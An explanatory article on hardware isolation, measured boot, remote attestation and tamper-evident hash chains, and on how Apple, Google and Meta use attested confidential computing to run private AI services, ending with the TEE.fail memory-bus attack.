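# Hardware isolation and tamper-evident records in the security of AI systems and critical infrastructure

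## How hardware isolation and tamper-evident records work

Hardware isolation uses the design of a processor, or a separate device, to keep one computation apart from everything else on the same machine. This protects data while the machine is working on it. A tamper-evident record is an account of what happened that someone can still alter or destroy, but not without leaving a mismatch that anyone who checks can find. Both appear in proposals for securing AI systems, industrial plants, medical data and software updates, usually as the layer underneath the other defences.

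Hardware isolation and tamper-evident records both address the problem that whoever controls a computer's operating system can normally read and rewrite everything on it. In a cloud data centre, the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server among several customers' virtual machines, has this power. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes an ordinary hypervisor as having complete read and write access to each customer's memory and processor registers. A dishonest administrator, or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, can copy encryption keys out of memory or change a program while it runs. Encrypting the disk and the network connection does not prevent this, because the processor has to decrypt the data before it can compute on it. Cloud companies use background checks and access audits to restrain people, but these do not remove the hypervisor's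 access. Someone who controls the building can also attach probes to the circuit board.

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, compared digital files with a scientist's laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to remove or insert an entry without leaving traces. Digital files lack this protection, so an administrator can edit a log and reset its date without leaving any sign of the change in the log.

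### Grades of isolation

The oldest method is physical separation, in which the sensitive work runs on its own machine in a locked room, with few or no network connections. No one else's software runs on the machine, which removes the leaks that come from sharing a processor. The owner still has to trust the people with keys to the room, the manufacturer, and whatever anyone carries in on a memory stick. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible. An organisation may therefore reasonably trust a device on its own premises but not the same model in someone else's possession.

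A separate security chip keeps only the most valuable secrets off the main processor. The trusted platform module (TPM) found in most PCs is a small cryptographic processor that generates keys, signs with them and keeps the private halves inside. A hardware security module (HSM) does similar work on a larger scale, typically as a card or a box in a data centre. Malware on the host may still get the chip to sign something it should not, but the malware cannot extract the key. The main computation still runs on the ordinary processor and is as exposed as before. The user has to trust the chip's maker and, with a TPM, the software that sends it measurements, since a TPM takes none itself. Cloud servers often use a virtual TPM, emulated in software, instead of a physical one. Its permanent memory is typically a file on the host (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*), and encrypting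 that file does not stop the host from restoring an older copy.

An enclave puts the isolated area inside the main processor. In the best-known example, Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the processor sets aside and encrypts a region of an application's memory. The operating system can start and stop the program but cannot read that region. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of how trusted execution environment (TEE) software is built, lists only three things that must be trusted: the processor, the firmware that runs the TEE, and the enclave's own code. However, developers usually have to split or adapt their program to fit inside the enclave.

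A confidential virtual machine isolates the whole guest system, including the operating system, so customers can move existing software into it without rewriting it. The main versions are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP. Customers must trust more code as a result, because any flaw in the guest's kernel is inside the protected area. For AMD's version, Asad and colleagues add that the chip must have no back door, AMD must keep its root keys safe, the firmware must have no exploitable flaws, and the ciphers must be secure.

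The customer must also trust whoever houses the server not to attack it physically. That party is typically the same company that runs the hypervisor, so the threat model covers attacks the company makes through software but not physical ones. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a proposal for confirming where a confidential virtual machine runs, also excludes physical attacks by the host, along with corrupt supply chains and undiscovered hardware flaws. The TEE.fail attack, which reads protected memory from the memory bus, is one of the physical attacks excluded.

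Eisoldt and colleagues raise an objection that does not depend on physical tampering. They examined the confidential virtual machines sold in public clouds and found that every major provider keeps control of critical parts of the software that customers have to trust, and that some also intervene in the process for checking it. Customers who accept this arrangement still have to trust the provider, whatever protections the processor offers.

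All four grades ultimately rely on a root of trust, a component that nothing above it can check. The *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), published by the Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium behind the TPM, defines roots of trust as elements that "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". Certificates can describe how a manufacturer built and tested the part, but they do not show what it is doing now. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that a customer replaces trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one.

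### Memory encryption

In AMD's design, an encryption engine sits in the memory controller, at the edge of the processor package. Data is unencrypted in the registers and caches inside the package, and the engine encrypts it on its way to the memory chips. A small separate processor on the same piece of silicon generates a fresh key for each virtual machine and loads it directly into the memory controller, so the hypervisor never holds it. The engine also mixes the physical address into the encryption, so equal values at different addresses produce different ciphertext. Equal values written to the same address at different times still produce the same ciphertext, and researchers have used this to infer what a protected machine was doing. Newer AMD chips can prevent the hypervisor from reading even the ciphertext.

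Encrypting a virtual machine's memory prevents the hypervisor from reading it but not from tampering with it. The hypervisor controls which physical page each of the virtual machine's addresses maps to, so it could restore old ciphertext or swap one page for another without decrypting anything. SEV-SNP counters this with a table that records each 4-kilobyte page's owner and the address where the page should appear.

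Suppose a virtual machine has stored a value at address A, in physical page X, and a hostile hypervisor tries to make A lead to page Y instead. The hypervisor must first enter Y in the table, using an instruction that always clears a flag only the virtual machine can set again. The next read of A then raises a fault. Since the virtual machine had already accepted a page at A, the fault means that the memory behind A has been changed, and the virtual machine should shut down. However, no TEE prevents the hypervisor from stopping a virtual machine at any time.

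### Hash functions and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the input is a password or a feature film. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards institute, gives three requirements for a sound hash function. Nobody should be able to find two different inputs with the same value (a collision), an input that produces a given value (a preimage), or a second input that shares the value of a given input.

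A generic attack tries inputs without exploiting the function's internals. Each try has a 1 in 2^256 chance of producing a given SHA-256 value, so finding a preimage, an input that hashes to that value, takes about 2^256 tries. Finding a collision, two inputs with the same hash, takes far fewer because any two of the attacker's own results may match. After q tries there are roughly q²/2 pairs, each with a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching, so a match becomes likely as q approaches 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine computing 10^18 hashes a second would need about ten trillion years to make that many tries.

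These figures assume the function has no mathematical flaw. Finding a collision in SHA-1, which has a 160-bit output, should take 2^80 tries, but cryptographers found a faster way. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If a single bit of the message changes, the check fails. In practice, signers sign the hash of a message, so a collision, where two documents have the same hash, would make one signature valid for both. A signature identifies a key, not a person, so anyone who steals the key can sign as its owner. The signature's security depends on a mathematical problem that nobody should be able to solve in reasonable time. AMD's processors, for example, sign with a scheme based on elliptic curves.

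### Secure boot and measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Firmware loads a bootloader, which loads the operating system's kernel. An attacker who alters an early stage controls all the later ones. With secure boot, each stage checks the digital signature on the next and refuses to run code without a valid one. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that honest vendors sometimes sign code that later turns out to have a security hole, and that the machine then needs a way to revoke it.

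In measured boot, each stage hashes the next before running it, and the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores the result. Measured boot doesn't block anything, so a machine may enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately.

The TPM keeps measurements in platform configuration registers, and software cannot write a value of its choice into one. Apart from a reset, the only way to change a register is to "extend" it by this rule, where H is the hash function and || means joining two values end to end:

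```
new = H(old || H(component))
```

Take a machine with firmware F, bootloader B and kernel K, and a register that starts at zero:

```
R0 = 000...0
R1 = H(R0 || H(F))
R2 = H(R1 || H(B))
R3 = H(R2 || H(K))
```

The owner notes R3 after a start that is known to be good. An intruder then replaces B with an altered bootloader B* and leaves F and K alone:

```
R1  = H(R0 || H(F))       the same as before
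R2* = H(R1 || H(B*))      differs from R2
R3* = H(R2* || H(K))      differs from R3
```

H(B*) differs from H(B) unless the intruder has found a second input with the same hash as B. The second step therefore gives a different result, R2*, which feeds the third step, so the final value changes even though K is unchanged.

B* is now running and can send the TPM any measurements, including the one for the genuine B. But the firmware measured B* before starting it, and no operation removes a single measurement from a register. To set the register to R3, the intruder would need to find a value d for which H(R2* || d) = R3, a preimage search of about 2^256 tries. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the firmware then measures B* again.

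The argument has a weakness at the beginning, since nothing measures the code that takes the first measurement. Designers put that code in read-only memory or somewhere else hard to change, and it is part of the root of trust. The argument also depends on the hash function. Osborn and Challener (2013) described 20-byte registers in the older TPM 1.2, the size of a SHA-1 value. TPM 2.0 allows parallel sets of registers for different hash functions, so a machine can move to a stronger one.

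A single final value also cannot show which component changed, so the machine keeps a list of the individual measurements outside the TPM. Anyone checking the machine replays the list through the rule. If the result equals the register's value, the list is accurate and the checker can judge each entry separately.

### Remote attestation

So far the measurement is a number inside one machine. Remote attestation carries it to someone elsewhere who has reason to doubt the machine's operator. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish the attester, which is the machine under examination, from the verifier that examines the evidence and the relying party that acts on the verdict. One company may play both of the last two parts. In its usual form the sequence runs as follows:

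1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The attester's hardware puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it with its attestation key.
3. The attester sends the report, and certificates link the attestation key to the manufacturer.
4. The verifier checks the signature and certificates, looks for its own nonce, and compares the measurements with reference values, meaning the measurements of software it already considers good.
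5. The relying party decides what to do, such as sending medical records or releasing a decryption key.

The nonce keeps a dishonest operator from replaying a report made before an intrusion. AMD's reports also have 64 bytes for data that the virtual machine supplies. Often the virtual machine creates the keys for its encrypted connection and puts a hash of the public key in that space. The other party can then confirm that the connection ends inside the attested machine rather than at a relay in front of it.

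A valid report establishes which software the hardware loaded, but not whether that software is trustworthy. As Asad and colleagues stress, an image with a back door still has a correct measurement, and a verifier will accept it if somebody has put that measurement on the approved list. Coverage is also limited. In a typical SEV-SNP start, the measurement includes the firmware, the kernel and the kernel's start-up settings, but not programs fetched later from disk or the network.

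Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't*, a practitioner's overview, adds that a report describes the machine at only one moment. It also says that a varied fleet of servers needs a separate reference value for step 4 for every combination of firmware, bootloader, kernel and settings, and that for the most part nobody maintains lists of these values.

All of this depends on the secrecy of the attestation key. Anyone who extracts the key can sign a report describing any software they choose. Researchers have used a chain of firmware flaws in the first generation of SEV-SNP processors to recover the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

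### Hash chains and time-stamps

The TPM's rule is a hash chain, in which each value depends on everything that came before it. Hash chains can also preserve a history, a use that predates the TPM. Haber and Stornetta wanted to certify when a document existed without having to trust the service that issued the certificate. A service that kept a copy of the document could read it, lose it, or collude with a client over the date. Haber and Stornetta proposed that clients send only the document's hash, and that the service add the time and sign the result. This solves the privacy and storage problems, but a dishonest service could still sign a false date.

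Their remedy was to link the certificates. The nth certificate C(n) contains its number, the time t, the client's identity id, the hash y of the document, and linking information L taken from the certificate before:

```
C(n) = ( n, t(n), id(n), y(n), L(n) )
L(n) = ( t(n-1), id(n-1), y(n-1), H(L(n-1)) )
```

The service cannot issue next month's certificate today, because the certificate would have to include requests that the service has not yet received. It also cannot backdate a document to last month, because other clients already hold the certificates that followed, and inserting a new entry between them would require a collision in the hash function H. The service also gives each client the identity of the next one. Anyone who doubts a certificate can contact that next client, compare certificates, and continue along the chain until satisfied.

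Haber and Stornetta acknowledged that the service could fabricate an entire false chain, long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. Someone who holds the only copy of any hash chain can change an early entry and recompute every later hash, which takes an ordinary computer seconds for a million entries. Other people can detect the change only if they have a copy of one of the original later hashes. The company Surety has run such a chain since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020). To rewrite the chain unnoticed, Surety would have to alter the newspapers that readers and libraries already own. Certificate Transparency, the public log of website certificates, applies the same idea with a tree of hashes instead of a chain.

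The 1991 paper also describes a scheme with no central service. The document's hash seeds a random-number generator that picks k users as witnesses, and each witness signs the hash and the time. A forger would need a document whose hash happens to pick only accomplices. If half of all users are corrupt and k is 100, finding one takes about 2^100 attempts.

If someone breaks the hash function behind a time-stamp, every stamp ever issued with it comes into question, unlike a break in a payment system's cryptography, which leaves past payments standing. Haber and Stornetta proposed stamping the old certificates again under a new hash function, which works only if the owner does it before the old one is broken.

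### Why "immutable" is too strong

A hash chain makes edits to a file detectable because the edited file no longer matches a value held elsewhere, but someone has to compare the two. It does not stop anyone from editing or deleting the file, even though vendors often call such records immutable.

A write-once storage device or service prevents a file from being overwritten or deleted, often until a set date. This is good protection against ransomware or a careless administrator, but it depends on a particular piece of hardware or, more often, on software that somebody administers. The owner can still destroy the device, or write an edited version to a new one and present that instead. Someone who receives a copy of the file cannot tell whether this has happened. Haber and Stornetta had this problem in mind when they insisted on stamping the data, "not the medium".

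A blockchain is a hash chain shared by many computers, with a rule for agreeing on the next entry. The Bitcoin paper cites Haber and Stornetta. Rewriting a blockchain requires either overpowering the other participants or persuading them to adopt the altered version. In Bitcoin, overpowering them takes more computing power than they have combined. Rewriting is very expensive on a large public network, but on a private one, where a handful of firms run all the computers, those firms may be able to change the record just by agreeing to do so.

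None of these methods can detect false input. If a technician holds a temperature sensor in ice water, the log will preserve the false reading with a valid signature. Similarly, a time-stamp shows that a document existed by a certain date, but not that its contents are true. Early stamping does help indirectly. Haber and Stornetta imagined a company that routinely stamps all its documents every day. By the time the company learns which documents are incriminating, it is too late to change them, so it would have to have falsified them before knowing it needed to.

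The table sets the techniques side by side. "Host" means whoever controls the operating system or hypervisor.

| Technique | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Truth of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical separation | Yes, except against people with access | Yes, except against people with access | In the owner's hands | No |
| Security chip (TPM, HSM) | For the keys inside it | For its keys and stored measurements | No, the host can cut it off | No |
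| Enclave or confidential virtual machine | Against the host's software; side channels and physical attacks remain | Against the host's software, in current designs such as SEV-SNP | No, the host can stop it | No |
| Secure boot | No | Only code with a valid signature starts | No | No |
| Measured boot with remote attestation | No | Reveals changed software, up to the time of the report | No | No |
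| Digital signature | No | Reveals changes and identifies the key | No | No |
| Hash chain with copies of its values elsewhere | Partly, since outsiders need only the hashes | Reveals changes to anyone who checks | No, entries can still be lost | No, but gives a date by which an entry existed |
| Write-once storage | No | Blocks overwriting while the device and its administrator are sound | Resists deletion, not destruction of the device | No |
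| Blockchain | No, participants can usually read it | Holds unless enough participants are overpowered or agree to a change | Good, through many copies | No |

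## Private AI services that run inside attested hardware: Apple, Google and Meta

A language model needs a question in unencrypted form to answer it, so whoever runs the server can normally keep a copy. Apple, Google and Meta have each built a service that aims to prevent even the company itself from doing this. The model runs on hardware with remote attestation, and the user's device checks the machine's attestation report before sending anything.

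Data can be processed while it stays encrypted, but Schneier calls the methods for doing so expensive and esoteric in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the practical substitute, and Schneier says it is valuable because it separates the party that runs a chip from the party that secures it. Apple, Google and Meta achieve this separation to quite different degrees.

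Much of the risk to users' data in an ordinary cloud service comes from carelessness. *Private Cloud Compute*, the June 2024 engineering post that introduced Apple's service, gives the example of a load balancer that logs thousands of requests while engineers track down a fault. Another example is an administrator who accidentally copies users' data while backing up a server during an outage.

### One request to Private Cloud Compute

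Apple built the first version entirely on its own chips. Each server has the same security hardware as an iPhone, including the Secure Enclave, a small separate processor that protects the keys but does not run the model. Apple's design puts the whole server inside the trusted area, rather than isolating a guest from its host. It also removes the tools an administrator would use to inspect the server, including the remote shell, interactive debugger and general-purpose logging. The server runs only code on a list that Apple has signed for that server, and nothing can be added to the list while the server is on.

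A request goes through these steps:

1. The phone puts together the prompt, the name of the model it needs and the settings for running it.
2. It contacts Apple's load balancer through a relay that another company operates, which hides the phone's IP address from Apple. The load balancer sees which model the request needs and a single-use credential, but nothing that identifies the user. It replies with a small set of servers that are probably free.
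3. The phone checks each server's certificate, which Apple issues only after inspecting the hardware, and its attestation.
4. The phone compares the attested measurements with the releases in a public transparency log and rejects any server whose software is not there.
5. The phone encrypts the request and wraps the decryption key for the remaining servers only. The relay and the load balancer cannot open it.
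6. One of those servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The phone cannot directly verify the deletion in step 6, so it relies on steps 3 and 4, which establish that the server is running known software that outsiders can examine to see whether it deletes what it should. In case some data survives by mistake, the Secure Enclave also generates new random encryption keys for the server's data storage at every restart and does not save the old ones, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

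The credential in step 2 has to show that the sender may use the service without showing who the sender is. Apple bases it on RSA blind signatures. In RSA, the signer publishes a modulus N and an exponent e, and keeps secret a second exponent d that reverses the effect of e. The device picks a token m and a random number r, and the exchange runs as follows:

```
device sends        b  = m · r^e        (mod N)
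signer returns      s' = b^d = m^d · r  (mod N)
device works out    s  = s' / r = m^d   (mod N)
anyone can check    s^e = m             (mod N)
```

Take N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, which are far too small for real use, with m = 4 and r = 10. The device sends 7, the signer returns 28, and dividing by 10 modulo 33 gives 16. Later the device presents the pair 4 and 16. Since 16³ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33, the signature is good. The signer knew who was asking when it signed, but at that point it saw only 7 and 28. A suitable r would connect those numbers to practically any token, so the signer cannot work out which device received this one. (Real schemes also hash and pad the token first.)

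### What an attacker with one server could get

Apple's threat model includes an attacker with physical access to a server and the skill to read what it is processing. Its defence, which it calls target diffusion, is to stop the attacker from choosing whose requests that server receives. The load balancer receives nothing that identifies the user, so it cannot send a particular person's requests to a particular machine, and each request is readable on only a few machines.

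Suppose, for illustration, that the fleet had 10,000 servers, each phone encrypted each request for 20 of them chosen at random, and an attacker controlled one server. That server would hold a usable key for 0.2% of requests. For someone who sent 1,000 requests, the chance that the server could read at least one would be 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. The attacker could therefore collect a random sample of strangers' requests but could not easily target a chosen person. The requests would not include names unless the prompts contained them, as prompts about people's messages and calendars often will. An attacker who also took over the load balancer could try to bias the selection of servers, and Apple says it has made the selection open to statistical auditing for that reason.

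### How much the log protects users from Apple

Apple writes and signs the software, so attestation alone would show only that the server is running something Apple has approved, and Apple could approve a version that copies prompts. The log in step 4 prevents Apple from using such a version without leaving a public record, because Apple would have to publish the version's measurement before any phone would connect to a server running it. Apple says nobody can remove a release from the log without detection, which is also true of Certificate Transparency logs.

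Apple logs the measurement of each software release before it publishes the software itself. It promises to publish within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the relevant updates are already available. A phone can therefore send a prompt to software that no outsider has read yet. The log lets researchers detect any misconduct by Apple afterwards, which is a strong deterrent for a company that markets its products on privacy, but it would not help people who had already sent prompts.

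Researchers get the compiled programs, a simulated server that runs on a Mac, and source code for some of the security-critical parts. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* gave anyone access to the tools and a detailed security guide, and offered rewards for finding flaws. The hardware is much harder for outsiders to inspect. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before it seals each server and arms a tamper switch, and an observer from outside the company monitors the checks when the server arrives. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) adds an examination by the accountants Ernst & Young of the company's statements about its provisioning controls from May 2025 to April 2026, which is evidence more about procedures than about chips. Apple itself designs the processor, signs the software and runs the building, so these servers lack the separation that Schneier describes.

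### Moving the service into Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would run some Private Cloud Compute work on Google Cloud, the first time it had put the service outside its own data centers. Apple now has to protect users' data from Google as well as from itself. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) lists three layers of hardware trust: Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing, and Google's Titan security chip.

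Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* treats confidential virtual machines as one defence among several. Side channels can still leak data to a hostile host, so users must also trust the host's firmware and operating system. Apple therefore applies the same rules on publication and administrator access to that software as to its own code. Google Cloud says it developed an open-source host stack with Apple for this purpose.

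Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the fleet. An attestation does not show where a chip is, but checking it against the ledger should make a key extracted from a chip outside the fleet useless. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors, so an attacker would have to break more than one. This is arguably stronger than the arrangement on Apple's own servers, at least against a dishonest or careless chip maker. Apple said it would phase in these protections during a summer preview.

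The service also does more than it did in 2024, when Apple promised that user data would stay on a server only until it returned the response. In July 2026, ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published policies, recorded a new contents page for Apple's security guide. The page lists an agent that holds conversations and uses tools over a persistent connection, with "bounded cross-request state". Some data therefore seems to be kept after a response is returned, within a limit. According to the same page, servers check other servers' attestations for the phone, which becomes necessary once an agent passes work between machines the phone has never contacted.

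### How Google's and Meta's services differ

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Google's Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026) describes a service for features such as summaries of unread messages. Both services follow the same general design as Apple's.

| | Apple, own servers | Apple on Google Cloud | Google Private AI Compute | Meta Private Processing |
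|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Apple silicon | Intel with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, Google Titan | AMD with SEV-SNP, Google's own TPUs | AMD with SEV-SNP, NVIDIA H100 GPUs |
| Who can inspect the software | Anyone, mostly as compiled programs | Anyone, on the same terms | Outside auditors | Researchers Meta considers eligible, but not the models or system prompts |
| What the company logs | Measurements of all code | The same, plus a ledger of hardware | Hashes of the server programs | Hashes of programs, models, prompts and authorised processors |
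| How it hides the user's identity | Outside relay, blind-signed credential | The same requirement as on Apple's servers | Outside relay, anonymous tokens | Outside relay, anonymous credentials |

The last row is nearly the same for all three companies. Each sends traffic through a third party's relay and replaces the user's account with a token that shows only that the request is legitimate. This hides the user's identity as long as the relay's operator and the AI company do not combine their information. The companies differ more in what the user's device can verify.

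In Meta's system, the WhatsApp app does the checking and has AMD's root key and the log operator's public key built in. When it connects, it makes the usual attestation checks and confirms that every listed piece of software has a valid log signature and is not on a revocation list. Meta publishes a new revocation list every three hours, and each list expires after a day, so an attacker cannot keep serving an old one that omits a withdrawn program.

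Google's phones check the front-end server. It connects to further servers and to TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The TPUs are not TEEs in the usual sense, but Google calls them a hardened platform with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". Google checks these machines against reference values it keeps internally and gives a secret key to those that pass. Phones communicate only with servers that can show they hold the key. Google publishes hashes of the server programs before they handle traffic, but when the service launched in November 2025, outside experts could not inspect the attestation evidence. Google said it planned to allow this in a future release, to reduce the risk that someone could modify the system without being detected. Until then, outsiders can confirm that Google published a hash but must trust Google that the servers run the matching program.

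Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps Meta's log and signs each entry. As Meta notes, it is a simple log and not a Merkle tree, so outsiders can fetch the entries but must rely on Cloudflare to keep the list complete and show everyone the same one. Cloudflare's signature confirms only that Meta submitted a program, not that the program is safe. Because Meta keeps its models and system prompts private, researchers can see from the log that a prompt has changed but can't read the new version.

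Google and Meta both hired the security firm NCC Group. For Google, NCC Group (2025) reviewed selected components, including the front-end server's source code, the relay and the log. For Meta, NCC Group (2025) reviewed the connection, the attestation, the virtual machines and the GPU set-up. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a separate audit, before the WhatsApp service launched, that found several serious flaws that broke the privacy model. Meta has fixed all of them.

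One of the flaws was that an attacker could replay attestations. Without a nonce, someone who steals a single connection key can keep presenting the old report with it and pass for a genuine server long after the real one has gone. Meta's current design includes a nonce. Exploiting these flaws did not require breaking AMD's chip. Trail of Bits concludes that any input the hardware does not measure, and any check a developer forgets, can give an attacker a way in.

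Companies that do not make their own chips may also want to offer private AI services. *OpenPcc* (2026) proposes an open design for serving language models on TEEs that anyone can buy.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

A TEE in the main processor is not enough for a large language model, because most of the model's computation runs on a GPU, a separate chip with its own memory. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read data passing between the processor and the GPU. NVIDIA's confidential computing extends the protected area to the GPU, and Meta's white paper describes how this works on the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU.

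The GPU starts first, and circuitry on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware and measures it, much as a PC does with secure and measured boot. The driver inside the confidential virtual machine then asks the GPU for a signed attestation report and compares it with reference measurements from NVIDIA. Meta also hard-codes the firmware versions it will accept. If anything fails to match, the virtual machine shuts down. Otherwise, the driver and the GPU set up an encrypted channel for everything that crosses the PCIe connection between them. The cipher, AES in GCM mode, also detects changes, so the host can't read a prompt in transit or alter it undetected. The GPU also locks its debugging port and performance counters, which a hostile host could use to observe its activity.

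The user's phone takes no part in this exchange. It relies on the virtual machine's software, which it has checked, to check the GPU. A mistake in the code that checks the GPU would break the chain of trust, but the phone's own checks would still pass.

The same technology can protect a model from the people who own the server. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a scheme in which a company delivers its model in encrypted form to a customer's data centre. An agent inside the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it to an outside key service. The key service has the evidence checked, if necessary by an online service that NVIDIA or Intel runs, and releases the decryption key only if both chips pass. NVIDIA acknowledges that the scheme has the usual limits of a TEE. It does not remove flaws in the application,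 and the server's owner can still stop the job.

Validating attestations appears to be the main difficulty for most organisations. VentureBeat cites a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, in which 18% of organisations were already using confidential computing in production, another 57% were piloting it, and 84% reported difficulty validating attestations.

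Hopper GPUs leave both their own memory and the traffic between GPUs unencrypted, which matters if an attacker has physical access. Meta argues that the memory is hard to tap because it is very fast and packaged right beside the processor. Traffic between GPUs travels over NVLink, a fast connection used when a model is too big for one GPU. To protect it, Meta relies partly on the link's speed and partly on the fact that nobody sells equipment for eavesdropping on it. These defenses make an attack difficult and expensive, but they are weaker than encryption. Researchers have already built equipment to eavesdrop on CPU memory for the TEE.fail attack.

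The Blackwell generation, which NVIDIA says Apple's service uses on Google Cloud, supports encryption on NVLink. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced the next generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to extend confidential computing across an entire rack, with encryption on every connection between the chips. A model that needs dozens of GPUs can then run without unencrypted links between them.

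### What the protection costs

Encryption takes time mainly where data leaves a chip. On a Hopper GPU, arithmetic should run at close to normal speed because the GPU's memory is unencrypted. Most of the extra work happens at the PCIe connection, so the slowdown depends on how much data crosses it. A 2,000-word prompt is about 12 kilobytes of text, while a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 140 gigabytes. A service that loads its model once and answers questions for a week therefore sends far less through the encrypted channel than one that keeps swapping models.

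A percentage slowdown is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model, hardware and workload, and a result from a single Hopper GPU does not apply to the newer racks. GPUs that share a model exchange data for every word they produce, and Blackwell and Rubin can encrypt that traffic too. VentureBeat gives the NVLink speed as 1.8 terabytes a second per GPU for Blackwell and 3.6 for Rubin, but these are rated speeds and do not show how much encryption reduces them.

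Privacy rules can add more computation than encryption does. AI services normally keep the intermediate results a model has computed for the earlier part of a conversation, so that the model needs to process only the newest message. Meta does not keep this cache between requests, because it would be a record of what the user said, so the phone sends the whole conversation again each time. If each exchange adds 500 tokens (the word fragments that models work with), the model has to process about 105,000 tokens over 20 exchanges instead of 10,000. Models process existing text much faster than they generate new text, so the service is far less than ten times slower, but the extra work grows with the square of the conversation's length, and better chips do not remove it.

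### The objection from encrypted messaging

WhatsApp is a harder case than a phone assistant because its messages are already end-to-end encrypted. Only the devices in a conversation hold the keys, and Meta's servers relay text they cannot decrypt. Private Processing began with message summaries, and Meta has kept adding to it. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes Incognito Chat, a text-only chatbot, and the planned Side Chat, which will let people use Meta AI inside an existing conversation, with that conversation as context.

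In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) present the objection from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. End-to-end encryption helps give a mathematical guarantee that the messaging company cannot read what people write. Portnoy and Klosowski are less worried about AI that runs entirely on the phone than about features that need a company's server, and they doubt whether a TEE there solves the problem.

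Meta would have to break the cipher or tamper with somebody's phone to read an end-to-end encrypted message. A message in Private Processing, however, exists in readable form on a machine in Meta's own building, and its secrecy depends on AMD's and NVIDIA's designs, the firmware and Meta's software having no serious flaws. In *AI Assistants*, de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues accept that TEEs are a practical way to run large models but argue that the guarantee is fundamentally different from that of end-to-end encryption. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a post that accompanied an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, dkg says confidential cloud computing rests on "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta.

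Meta's white paper gives this argument some support. It describes a TEE as protecting data even from people with physical access to the hardware, but it also lists unencrypted GPU memory, unencrypted links on Hopper, and side channels that AMD considers out of scope. The lack of eavesdropping equipment on the market gives some reassurance about a thief or a rogue technician, but much less about a company that designs its own data centres and could pay someone to build the equipment. Part of the worry applies equally to ordinary WhatsApp messages, because Meta also writes the app that encrypts them and, for the AI service, checks the attestation.

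The companies respond by comparing these services with the usual alternative, a chatbot whose owner can read everything. Meta acknowledges that Private Processing needs different guarantees from end-to-end encryption, and says it is for cases where end-to-end encryption is impossible and the phone is not powerful enough. Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, adds that people who do not feel safe asking about a worrying symptom may not ask, and that litigation can expose intimate fragments of millions of conversations, as the *New York Times* case against OpenAI showed. A provider that cannot read the conversations has much less to hand over. On this view, a promise of confidentiality needs a minimum technical guarantee behind it, which TEEs provide.

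Both sides can be right, because they compare Private Processing with different alternatives. It clearly leaves people better off if they would otherwise paste a private conversation into an ordinary chatbot. But someone who would otherwise have used no AI has put a message that only its participants could read on a company's server, where the protection is good but breakable. Adding an AI button to a messaging app will attract both groups, and nobody can say in advance which will be larger.

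Consent is the other difficulty. EFF wants AI features to stay out of encrypted conversations unless users opt in, with an easy way to turn them off. Meta says its features are optional and that nothing goes to Private Processing without the user's action. But when one member of a group asks for a summary of unread messages, most of the text sent to the server was written by other members. Those who object can keep their messages out of AI features with WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting, but they have to know about it and use it.

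## TEE.fail: reading protected memory from the memory bus

Google and Meta run their private AI services on Intel or AMD processors that encrypt their memory, as does Apple on Google Cloud. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company disclosed an attack on that encryption, described in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They placed a circuit board called an interposer between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between the two. From the recordings they recovered secret keys, including the key used for a fully updated Intel server's attestations.

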